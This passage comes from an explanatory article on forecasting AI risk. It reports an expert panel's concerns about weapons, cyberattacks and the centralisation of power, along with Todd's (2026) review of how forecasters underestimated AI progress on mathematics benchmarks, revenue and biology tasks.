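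When the experts named their top three concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included the centralisation of power. Wider access could increase the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, but restricting it could make the centralisation of power worse. Both concerns stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures. One anonymous participant thought that measures such as mandatory tests before release would help, but that "material residual risk remains as models diffuse".

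The panel rated risks but did not vote on whether developers should publish weights. An expert who fears cyberattacks might want fewer people to have powerful models, or might want every defender to have one.

### A poor record on progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to score than forecasts of disaster, and most of the recent ones were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd calculates that a forecaster would have been fairly accurate by predicting that whatever those executives expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

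Todd reports that he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Revenue is a rough measure of use, so the forecasters probably underestimated how quickly access would widen as well as how capable the models would become.

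None of this shows that people have underestimated harm, because a mathematics score doesn't measure how many people want to attack or how much damage they would do. A forecaster who expected too little of AI may have underestimated how useful it would be for defence as well as for attack.

Forecasts about biology are a useful check because they covered both an AI ability and its practical effect. Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The superforecasters, who were among the worst at predicting AI's progress in Todd's review, made the best predictions of the laboratory trial's results.

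Todd's findings give forecasters more reason to revise when they expect an ability to arrive than how much they expect it to raise the risk of harm. An expert who believes that some ability would make an epidemic five times as likely may still be right if the ability arrives in 2025 instead of 2032. But a government that had planned to have DNA screening in place by 2032 would be seven years late.
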